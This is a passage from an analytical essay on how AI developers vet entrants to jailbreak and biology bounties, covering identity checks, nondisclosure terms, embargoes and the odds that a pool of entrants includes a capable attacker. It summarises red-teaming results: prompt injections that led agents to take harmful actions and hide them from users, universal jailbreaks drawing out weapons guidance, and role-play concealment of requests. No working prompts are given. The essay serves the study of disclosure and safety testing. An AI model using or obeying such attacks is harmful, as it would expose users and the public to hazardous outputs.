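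Having few places also gives the organiser a good deal of protection. If it drew 20 entrants at random from the 1,000 without screening them, the chance of admitting at least one of the two malicious applicants would be about 4%. Screening first would cut that to just under 1%. Real selection isn't random, though, and a malicious applicant with a strong CV could be much more likely to get in.

Most of the harm comes from rejecting people on a single flag. The Council advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation. Suppose the organiser gave the 52 flagged applicants a second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it, and rejected only those who failed both. It would turn away two or three honest people instead of 50 and would still stop 64% of the malicious ones. A truly independent second check is hard to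 find, though. An interviewer who has read an applicant's file will tend to suspect the applicant for the same reasons, and the Council found no serious research on combining security screens in this way.

Trusting the screen too much is also dangerous. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An organiser could make the same mistake by giving entrants a more dangerous version of the model, or watching them less closely, because they had all passed vetting.

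### What an identity check can do anyway

The best argument for checking identity, even if the check can't reveal intent, is that people behave differently when somebody knows who they are.

Deterrence is the most obvious benefit. The Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value as a deterrent despite its poor accuracy, because people believed it worked. An identity check is a sounder deterrent, because an organiser who has seen an entrant's passport can give the name to the police. A nondisclosure agreement adds to the deterrent because the organiser can sue an entrant who breaks it.

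Identity checks do more to prevent leaks than to prevent the worst deliberate misuse. They should work well at deterring an entrant with a career to lose from showing off a jailbreak online or being careless with files. But they should be a weak deterrent to someone who is planning mass murder and does not expect to have a career afterwards.

A known identity also makes misuse easier to trace. If entrants work only through accounts that the organiser controls, the organiser can log every prompt under a real name. Tracing gets harder once the information has left the contest. If a method discovered by one entrant turns up elsewhere, the organiser has an obvious person to ask, but if 40 entrants have seen the same dangerous answer, any of them could have leaked it. Even in the anthrax case, where investigators had a particular flask and a known custodian, the scientific link to the letters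 was still open to dispute.

Finally, identity checks make it harder for people to evade a ban by opening another account. Bugcrowd gave this as a reason for making checks compulsory, after seeing people use several accounts to get round its enforcement. HackerOne, a rival platform, limits each person to one verified profile and threatens a permanent ban for anyone who submits altered documents or has someone else do the check, according to its guide *ID Verification*. In a jailbreak contest, a one-profile limit would stop one person from entering under several names and using each to test a different variant of an attack against the organiser's moderation.

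An organiser that pays prizes may have to identify the winners anyway. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* notes that financial regulation already required platforms to verify people before paying them. An organiser can therefore choose when to check identities and whether to check people who never win, but it probably cannot pay a large prize to someone it has never identified.

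### Earlier checks on bounty platforms

Bug bounty platforms traditionally checked a researcher's identity at payout. In October 2026, Intigriti described an industry-wide move to checking it before a researcher can submit a report for a reward. Bugcrowd announced its requirement for May, and HackerOne introduced one between July and September. Both left their unpaid disclosure programmes open to unverified researchers.

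The platforms were mainly trying to control spam. AI tools had made it easy to produce bug reports in bulk, many of them wrong, and Bugcrowd wanted every report to be traceable to a responsible person. It had also seen people try to use its verdicts on their reports to train AI systems. None of this required the platforms to judge whether a researcher was dangerous.

The most useful figures come from *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an account by HackerOne's head of operations. In the quarter when the check began, HackerOne received a record number of reports, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 130% more than a year earlier. Lee also writes that the ratio of useful reports to noise was improving.

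That improvement cannot be attributed to the identity check alone. HackerOne had already tightened its rules in the spring, and in the same months as the check it hired more reviewers and began using AI agents to close clear-cut bad reports. The agents now handle close to half of all reports. There was also no comparison group without the check.

The figures show that a platform can demand identity documents without losing most of its researchers. They reveal very little about whom it lost, because Lee gives no count of researchers who left or failed the check. The loss of 20 unusually good people would not be noticeable in a total that was growing by more than a fifth each quarter. Losing a few such people may not matter much for a bug bounty, but it is a greater risk for a contest that is looking for one method the developer missed.

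### Who is lost

Some of those people work under pseudonyms. HackerOne's *Create an Account* tells newcomers that they needn't use their real names, because some hackers want to remain anonymous. They might have an employer who would object to the work, or worry about being prosecuted or harassed for it. Under HackerOne's newer rule, the company verifies researchers itself, does not show their verification status to the organisations whose software they test, and offers them an email alias. A researcher can therefore be anonymous to the client but not to HackerOne. The rule still loses people who won't show identity documents to anyone. OpenAI's bounty offers less anonymity, because applicants give their names directly to the company whose model they want to attack.

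Others are willing to identify themselves but fail for practical reasons. Anyone whose identity document is not supported by HackerOne's contractor is ineligible, without exception. HackerOne also tells applicants not to use a VPN, which hides a user's location, during the check. This is a sensible precaution against fraud, but it is awkward for security researchers in countries where using the open internet is risky. The minimum age is 18, though HackerOne invites younger people to ask about alternatives.

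People without an institution have nobody to confirm that they have a legitimate need for access. In the Select Agent Program, a registered laboratory usually does this, and there were only 264 active registered entities in 2024. Relying on laboratories makes sense for anthrax, which has little honest use outside one, but it makes less sense for a contest that a person can complete at home. An affiliation does give the organiser someone to contact and an employer who may notice odd behaviour. But the person the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had an excellent affiliation, so the lack of one seems a weak reason for suspicion.

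Programmes for more sensitive work can be even harder on independent researchers. HackerOne's Clear tier requires a criminal background check and at least $15,000 in lifetime bounty earnings, which excludes newcomers even if they have clean records. AI developers also use tiers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that Anthropic now has three tiers of verified access to Claude's more advanced cybersecurity abilities, aimed at security teams. Tiers let an organiser require less vetting for people who will see little sensitive material, but someone who works alone may still find it hard to reach the tier with the interesting work.

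Some programmes exclude people by nationality, whatever their conduct. The Select Agent Program bars nationals of designated countries, and some clients of HackerOne Clear accept only researchers with a particular citizenship or residency. *How do you screen security researchers?* (Dumanhug, 2019) describes a smaller platform that was open to hackers from anywhere except countries under US export sanctions or trade restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The law may forbid an organiser to pay people from such countries or share technology with them. Excluding them may also improve security, because a hostile government can put pressure on its citizens or their families. But a passport is very weak evidence of an applicant's intentions, and a government that wanted an agent in a contest could recruit someone with an accepted nationality.

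A screen that treats a missing name, a missing employer or a foreign passport as a warning sign will flag the same sorts of people every time, so the honest people lost in the base-rate example, about 50 in 1,000, would not be a random 5%. The Council saw a similar risk with the polygraph, citing evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the bodily responses examiners expect from liars. The organiser could replace a random 50 from the remaining applicants and lose very little. But the 50 flagged by this screen are the applicants least like everyone else, so their replacements will probably resemble the people already in the pool.

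## Nondisclosure agreements

Applicants who pass every check for OpenAI's or Anthropic's biology bounty still have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Those who refuse exclude themselves, which shrinks the pool just as the organiser's rejections do.

### What an agreement can cover

The NDA for OpenAI's first biology bounty covered prompts, completions, findings and communications, which carry very different risks. OpenAI kept the same wording for GPT-5.5. When it announced the current programme, it did not describe what the agreement covers.

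Completions are the model's answers. A correct answer to a hazardous question is dangerous whoever publishes it, and it stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the flaw that allowed it. Keeping completions secret mainly protects the public, though it also spares the developer some embarrassment. There is no obvious date on which that secrecy should end.

Anyone who reads a universal jailbreak prompt can use it until the developer blocks it, so keeping the prompt secret protects both the public and the developer. Secrecy protects the public less after a fix, but it still helps because the same prompt may work on a rival's model or on the next version of the same model.

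Findings include the bare fact that somebody broke the safeguards, how badly, and how long the fix took. Knowing that a jailbreak exists might encourage an attacker to keep looking, which is a reason for silence until the developer fixes the flaw. After that, silence about the fact mainly protects the developer's reputation. It also skews the news, because an entrant bound by a broad NDA cannot announce a successful jailbreak, while the company is free to announce that testers failed to find one. For example, Insurance Journal (2026) relays Anthropic's announcement that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty for its model Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

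An entrant's communications with the organiser show how it graded a submission, whether it paid and how long it took to reply. Little of this would help anyone make a weapon, unless the messages quote prompts or answers, which the agreement already covers. The messages may also contain ordinary business secrets, such as details of an unreleased model, but keeping the rest confidential protects only the developer.

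Anthropic's terms are just as broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, quote a rule against disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent. The rule therefore still applies after a fix has removed the simplest reason for secrecy. Anthropic could give consent freely, but entrants have to sign before finding out whether it does.

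OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted roughly the normal secrecy terms for a private software bounty. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a blog post critical of bounty platforms, quotes HackerOne's rule that hackers who accept a private invitation agree never to disclose the bugs they submit. The duty continues after they leave the platform, and a second breach brings a permanent ban. Such terms may not suit flaws that affect the public and several companies at once.

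### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument

The fullest case against broad agreements comes from Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company can fix it may cause serious harm, but they object to the agreements' other restrictions.

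Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that broad NDAs deter skilled people. Someone who finds a jailbreak can enter a bounty and stay silent indefinitely, or publish it on social media, and they write that many choose to publish. If they are right, a broad agreement partly defeats its own purpose, because people who refuse to sign it can still publish a working method immediately.

They also argue that the agreements block warnings about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. In research by one of the two, simple combinations of public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An entrant who reports such a method to one developer may not be free to tell the others or a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave first write that the agreements prevent such warnings, but later call the position "legally ambiguous". The second claim is safer because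 the published summaries don't settle the point. But an entrant who is unsure and has no lawyer will probably keep quiet anyway.

Finally, they argue that the developer decides whether a submission counts as a serious jailbreak, often using criteria that entrants cannot see, and has a reason to grade low because it likes to advertise that its model withstood outside attack. Disputes over grading occur in every bounty, but under an NDA that covers communications, an entrant who thinks the grade was wrong cannot show anyone else the correspondence, and must stay silent about the jailbreak even if the developer pays nothing for it.

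Looser terms would bring both men credit and publications, because Barton-Cooper has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and FAR.AI has found them in models from every leading developer. Organisations like FAR.AI would also be natural partners for the independent reporting body that the essay proposes. But FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release, which gives Gleave some reason not to offend it. Their experience also makes them useful witnesses. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

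They go too far in writing that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a dedicated email address, and its security bounty rules of May 2026 give another. Neither document requires the sender to sign anything first. But both exclude jailbreaks from the scope of the programme, so it is unclear whether the promise not to sue good-faith researchers covers the sender.

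### The developers' case

In its announcements, OpenAI states the NDA requirement without giving a reason. Anthropic has come closer to giving one, but in documents about cyberattacks, not in defence of its biology NDA.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no model can be made immune to every jailbreak. Anthropic therefore aims, with its safety partners, to find and fix the major ones before malicious people can use them. It adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. An AI developer may need more time to fix a jailbreak than a software company needs to patch a flaw, and publication during that time does more damage.

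Raters using Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score on the last criterion, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication therefore raises a jailbreak's severity score even though the model has not changed.

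Some people would use what participants disclosed. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company said in September it had stopped bad actors from using its models for purposes including research that could have led to biological weapons.

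The case for silence before a fix is strong, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't dispute it, but one person's silence does not stop another from finding the same thing. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic no longer expects the flaws it reports in other companies' software to stay private for months, since another model is increasingly likely to find a bug that one model has found. People already use AI to search for jailbreaks too. The score of zero that Anthropic's scale gives a confidential report is therefore generous, and should probably rise with time.

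Requiring participants to stay silent is harder to justify after a jailbreak has been fixed. The best argument for it is that fixes are partial. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A variation on the technique may still get through, and a later model may be vulnerable again, so the full text of a fixed jailbreak can still give an attacker a head start. This is a reason to keep the prompt secret for longer, but not to hide the fact that it once worked.

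### Do people refuse to sign?

Broad NDAs may deter entrants, but the evidence that people object to them is mostly anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the reaction to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, where most comments were critical. One user wrote that the work was very much within their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it.

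These comments show that some people object, but not how common the objection is among people who could break the model. Complaining on a forum takes little effort, and some of the complainers would never have applied or would have been rejected.

The best survey of ordinary bug hunters found that limits on disclosure ranked low among their concerns. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) had 159 hunters rate 54 features of their work. Restrictive disclosure rules and NDAs ranked 14th of 16 challenges. Permission to disclose publicly ranked 12th of 15 considerations in choosing a programme, far below money.

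The survey's method gives a sense of the distances involved. Each factor has an estimated worth, π, and the probability that a hunter ranks factor *j* above factor *k* is

π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*).

Slow or missing replies, the top challenge, had a worth of 0.130, compared with 0.041 for limits on disclosure. Under the model, a hunter would therefore call slow or missing replies the bigger problem about 76% of the time.

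This is decent evidence that NDAs do not leave software bounties without participants, but it applies poorly to contests over hazardous capabilities. Akgul and colleagues surveyed people who were already hunting bugs, and acknowledge that they probably missed people who had wanted to take part but couldn't. They also recruited most of the 159 by writing to hunters who had a public bug report, and who had therefore found somewhere that let them publish. An academic who studies jailbreaks, and whose career depends on papers, could feel very differently about NDAs than a hunter who lives on rewards.

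Secrecy also mattered to the hunters indirectly. Their second-biggest challenge was disagreement over how a company had judged a report, and an NDA on communications hides such disputes. Seeing other people's disclosed bugs was the third most useful platform feature. Eighteen of the 24 hunters interviewed learned from such reports, and ten used them to judge whether a programme was worth their time. So individual hunters will work under an NDA, but they rely on reports from people who aren't bound by one. If every contest on biological hazards is secret, newcomers can't learn from past reports or tell which organisers are fair.

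An organiser could measure how many people refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement using records it very likely already has. It would count the people it invited or accepted, those who saw the agreement, those who signed and those who submitted something, and ask those who dropped out why. It should split the totals by experience, since losing two of the five strongest candidates is worse than losing 20 weak ones.

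Those figures would still miss people who read about the NDA and never applied. To reach them, an independent survey could ask researchers who have published jailbreaks which bounties they considered and why they stayed away. A better test would randomly offer accepted applicants either the broad agreement or a narrower one and compare how many sign. If 80% signed the broad one and 90% the narrow one, the organiser would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A single closed contest is probably too small for that, so organisers would have to combine several rounds. NDAs plausibly keep out skilled people, but nobody has measured this yet.

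### Anthropic's open cyber programme

Anthropic already runs a jailbreak programme on much looser terms. It launched on HackerOne in summer 2026 and covers jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Participants can also report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

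| Programme | NDA | Publication | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Yes | No permission in the published rules | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | No | Once timing is agreed | Allowed |
| Anthropic, flaws in its own systems | None in the published rules | Once Anthropic confirms in writing | Allowed |

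Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government responded to the Amazon finding with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic then had a strong reason to show that it took cyber jailbreaks seriously.

That may well be why the programme exists, but it explains the terms less well. Anthropic had offered very similar terms for flaws in its own systems since at least February 2025, when it said it supported researchers' right to publish and asked them to send separate reports to every AI company affected. The cyber programme may have adopted the customs of computer security, while the biology bounty came from a field that is used to secrecy. The "open" terms are also less open than they sound, because researchers who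 find flaws in Anthropic's own systems must wait for the company's written confirmation before telling the public, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it.

The difference in hazard justifies the difference in nondisclosure terms for the model's answers. If a jailbroken model reveals a software vulnerability, the vendor can patch it, and Anthropic cites a long-held view in security that responsible publication helps defenders more than attackers. Nobody can protect people against a pathogen within a month, and a published recipe would help attackers much more than defenders.

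The justification is weaker for jailbreak methods, because a method may work in more than one subject. A researcher could publish a cyber jailbreak under the open programme, and somebody else could adapt it to biology. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for different subjects, which should make this harder, though perhaps not impossible. If the company lets people publish cyber methods after coordination, it must think that risk is tolerable, so it could also allow at least a general description of a biology jailbreak after a fix.

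The subject of a finding makes almost no difference to the risk of disclosing that it exists or how the organiser dealt with the participant. For example, "Anthropic took 40 days to fix my jailbreak" is no more useful to a terrorist if the jailbreak concerned biological viruses than if it concerned malware.

### Narrower agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first choice is a nondisclosure agreement that covers only harmful outputs and full prompts. Entrants could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. This would keep secret nearly everything that the developers have given a reason to keep secret.

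Deciding what counts as general is difficult. "I hid the request in a long role-play" is probably harmless because the trick is well known. If the idea is new, though, one sentence might be enough for a skilled attacker, or an AI agent told to try variations, to reproduce the attack. The organiser could reasonably ask to see a description before publication and remove details that would help someone do this. The organiser should have a fixed time to reply and no power to remove the result itself, because otherwise the review becomes another veto.

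An embargo, a ban on publication that later expires, would limit how long participants must stay silent. Anthropic uses short embargoes for flaws in other people's software. From January 2027, it will generally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and lesser ones after 45. Zorz reports that it will negotiate longer periods where a fix is hard to deploy or requires a change to an internet standard. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* also lets it shorten the wait between a patch and the full details if early publication would help defenders stop an ongoing attack. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* instead require a researcher who wants a reward to tell nobody but Apple about a flaw until the company has released the fix and published a security advisory.

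Both kinds need changes before they suit a biology bounty. Under Apple's rule, a developer can prevent disclosure indefinitely by never fixing the flaw. A fixed deadline avoids this, but it works in software because vendors fear that the details will be published, and no responsible entrant would publish a working biological jailbreak just because 30 days had passed. A workable compromise might be to let the entrant publish the flaw's existence and severity at the deadline, even if the flaw remains, but withhold the prompt until the developer has blocked it and checked that it fails on newer models. The answers would stay secret permanently. This would put less pressure on developers than a software deadline does, but far more than they face now.

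A developer that runs its model on its own servers can protect all its users at once, so in this respect it needs less time than a software company. Users of ordinary software may take months to install a patch, and publishing the details endangers them in the meantime. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within about 18 days of the government's order, although it was under unusual pressure and the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. Deadlines can also slip. In November Anthropic was still holding serious reports that had passed its own 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

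The easiest change to defend is an exception that lets entrants warn governments and other affected developers. It doesn't involve telling the public, and a developer that doesn't know about a flaw can't fix it. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information. These channels help, but the developer decides what to pass on. An exception would let the entrant give a warning even when the developer thinks the matter too minor to report. It should name the recipients and require a secure channel, because every company that receives a method that still works could leak it. The exception would achieve little if the company receiving the warning ignored it.

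Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually hand much of this to an independent clearinghouse, which would take in reports, grade them against a common standard, alert every affected company and end the embargo. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, a coalition of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to that centre. A clearinghouse would help most with grading, since the company whose reputation is at risk would no longer grade the reports. It would also hold a collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals.

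All of these remedies assume a fixable flaw, and a capability contest may not reveal one. If an entrant gets much more out of an unguarded model than the developer did, the entrant has shown that the developer's estimate was too low. A patch cannot change that, so an embargo that lasted until the fix would never end. Here the agreement should keep the method and the answers secret but release the score, perhaps after giving the developer a few weeks to revise its assessment and strengthen its safeguards. SecureBio has already published its scores for the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, so developers can evidently accept this.

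## Invitation-only pools and the number of entrants

Expertise screens, identity checks and nondisclosure agreements all make the pool smaller. A smaller pool is less likely to include someone who can elicit capabilities that the developer couldn't. The size of this effect depends on how rare such people are and how well the organiser identifies them.

### How the odds change with numbers

Suppose the developer's tests missed a method, and 1 in 100 possible entrants could find it. An organiser who admits 20 people at random has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. With 400 people the chance is 98%. In general, if a share *p* of possible entrants can find the method and *n* of them take part, the chance is

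1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Vetting changes the share of entrants who can succeed (*p*) as well as the number of entrants (*n*). If it raises the share to 1 in 20, a pool of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one person who can succeed. An organiser would need about 100 random entrants to match that. If vetting lowers the share, the pool has fewer people and each is less likely to succeed. This can happen when an organiser selects for something that has little to do with the skill the task requires.

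| Pool | Share who can find the method | Chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 400 at random | 1 in 100 | 98% |
| 20 after good vetting | 1 in 20 | 64% |
| 20 after bad vetting | 1 in 200 | 10% |

Even the 20 well-vetted entrants do much worse than the 400. About 18% of the 20 would have to be able to find the method for the smaller pool to match the larger one, and organizers are unlikely to select that well from an application form.

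Extra entrants matter less as the pool grows. If the share is 1 in 100, going from 20 random entrants to 40 raises the chance from 18% to 33%, but going from 400 to 800 adds less than two percentage points. Nobody knows the true share in advance, so even an organiser with several hundred entrants can't be sure the pool is large enough. If the share is 1 in 1,000, a pool of 400 has only a 33% chance.

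The formula can also overstate the organiser's chance of success, because it assumes that anyone who can find the method will. Some able people never start, and others give up early. If only half of them put in enough work, *p* is half as large. For the same reason, *n* should count only the people who do the work, not everyone who could have applied. OpenAI takes applications for its biology bounty from around the world, and Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) reported in July that its readers could apply, though selection was not guaranteed. A wide call like this gives the organiser more people to choose from, but the pool grows only if the organiser accepts more of them. The formula also assumes that entrants succeed or fail independently, which is less true the more alike they are.

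The organiser of a capability contest wants the highest possible score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 random entrants will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 400 about 3.0. If the organiser instead gives all 400 a qualifying test and admits the top 20, the result depends on how well the test predicts contest scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of those 20 will score roughly 2.7, nearly as high as the best of the 400. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure falls to about 2.2, which is only a little better than 20 random entrants would achieve. A small pool can therefore do well if the organiser has a good test for choosing it. The correlations and the bell curve are assumptions made for illustration, and the number of entrants matters more if a few people are far better than everyone else.

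A larger pool is also more likely to include someone dangerous. In the earlier example with two malicious people among 1,000 applicants, drawing 400 entrants at random instead of 20 would raise the chance of admitting at least one from about 4% to 64%. The screen in that example would cut the 64% to about 16%. That risk may be tolerable in a jailbreak bounty but is hard to accept in a capability contest.

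### Evidence from software bounties

Most of the data on the number of entrants comes from software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using records of rewards paid to researchers. The number of bugs discovered grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10 (± 0.03), slightly faster than in proportion. At that rate, twice as many researchers find about 2.14 times as many bugs, and 20 times as many researchers find about 27 times as many.

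Individual researchers found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each person finds the bugs that suit their particular combination of skills and mindset, then has a much harder time finding more. At that point, many researchers move on to a newly launched programme. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise managers to focus on recruiting people who are new to a programme rather than keeping those who have already done well. They also warn that private programmes face a harder task, because selecting participants is costly and "de facto reduces the pool". They had no data on private programmes, so they inferred this from public ones.

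The exponent probably overstates the benefit of a crowd. A record of rewards omits anyone who searched and found nothing, and if the study counted only people who had found at least one bug, more researchers would mean more bugs almost by definition. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed, since a programme with many easy bugs will attract more people. It is safer to conclude only that newcomers to the larger programmes kept earning rewards for bugs that others had missed.

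Extra entrants are less valuable in contests over hazardous capabilities than in software bounties. A newcomer to a software bounty can search a part of a large website that nobody else has examined, but everyone in a jailbreak bounty attacks the same safeguards with the same few questions. A software company also benefits from each new bug it can fix, whereas a contest organiser mainly needs to know whether *anyone* can beat the developer's own tests. If ten entrants find the same method, the organiser learns little more than it would from one. In the example where 1 in 100 people can find the method, the expected number of such people rises from 0.2 in a pool of 20 to 4 in a pool of 400. This growth is proportional to the size of the pool, much like Maillart and colleagues' result, but the organiser gains most of the benefit from the first finder.

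Software companies can often find a serious bug by other means later and patch it. But if a contest misses the one method that matters, the developer may release the model believing that its own tests were adequate. The organiser therefore has more reason to pay for a high chance of a single discovery than a company has to pay for a slightly longer list of bugs.

A programme can also get better results without more participants. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported to Google in 2023 and 2024. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in the most sensitive areas from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the following six months, reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to about 4.7. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards had not changed, showed no statistically significant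 rise.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the rewards increased, but they now included a small group of very productive researchers. Researchers already in the programme also found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are of two types. Professionals earn much of their income from security research and choose programmes that pay more. Incidental researchers report a bug they came across while using a product, and a bigger reward makes little difference to them. The data do not show whether the productive newcomers were more skilled, worked harder because the rewards were larger, or had left another company's programme. Something other than the rewards could also have changed that summer, though Wang and colleagues knew of no major change at competing programmes.

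If the same holds for AI, OpenAI may have improved its pool more by doubling its top biology reward in July 2026 than it would have by admitting a few dozen extra people. But Google could judge newcomers by the reports they sent in, whereas the organiser of an invitation-only contest has to identify the best ones beforehand. A bigger prize will not help if the organiser turns those people down.

### A public competition to attack AI agents

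An open competition on AI agents has produced better evidence about how unevenly entrants contribute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week event run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Entrants planted instructions in material that the agents read, trying to make them take harmful actions and conceal those actions from the user. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

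The top 50 entrants, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. On average, each made roughly 4,800 attempts and had 150 successes, compared with about 80 attempts and 2.5 successes for each of the other entrants. The two shares are similar, so the leading entrants seem to have had more successes mainly because they made more attempts. This comparison is approximate, since the 50 most active entrants may not have been exactly the 50 most successful.

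The right 50 people would have produced nearly all the successes, which could justify a small pool if the organiser were able to identify them beforehand. Fifty people drawn at random from the 464 would on average have included five or six of the top 50 and produced about 11% of the successes. If the leaders stood out mostly for their persistence, an application form asking about affiliation and experience would not have helped much to find them, but a short trial might have, because the organiser could see who kept going.

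Some discoveries depended on very few people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several of the competition's 41 scenarios. One person contributed every attack in the widest-ranging family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each contributed a whole family. Someone else might eventually have found the same attacks, but an organiser who left out the contributor of the widest-ranging family could have lost the competition's most widely applicable result while keeping more than 99% of the entrants.

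Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded about once in 200 attempts. The steady rise suggests that a longer or larger competition would have produced more successes, but not necessarily more methods. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the data, so an entrant could still add to the total by rewording an attack that had already worked. The totals for some models rose faster for a while, possibly because entrants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

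These figures probably make attacks look easier than they would be in a biology bounty, because Gray Swan asked AI companies to switch off the extra filters that some of them put around their models. Such filters are often the main obstacle in a biology bounty. The subject was also safe enough for an open contest. Public contests of this kind seem to be growing. This one had a prize pool of $40,000. Gray Swan offered $300,000 when it relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

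### Anthropic's invited programme and public demonstration

Anthropic has run both an invited contest and an open one on related versions of its safety classifiers, which makes them the nearest thing to a direct comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited programme. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to grade their answers to open-ended questions for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, all but six through the application process. The vetting was fairly lenient, since about half the applicants got in and some were new to jailbreaking.

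Only about 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. If 1 in 100 people could have found a universal jailbreak, the chance of having at least one such person fell from 98% with all 405 to 84% with the 183 who became active. Many closed contests are likely to admit fewer people than the roughly 220 Anthropic lost.

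Sharma and colleagues estimate that the active entrants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours each. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions, though nine met it for more than six. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system. Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

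After the invited programme, Anthropic ran a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025, in which anyone could try to get through eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, it would have had the same result as the invited programme.

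| | Invited programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers had passed, then usually one retry | Automatic grading during the attack |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

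The figure of 339 entrants may be too low. Anthropic's chart gives the same number for people who passed the first question, so others may have tried it and failed.

The two groups attacked different systems, so openness may not explain why the open contest succeeded. The invited entrants faced a prototype that would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a product. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had an improved version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, and the public seems to have attacked something close to it. Because this version refused so much less, it may well have been easier to break, even though it did about as well as the prototype in Anthropic's automated tests.

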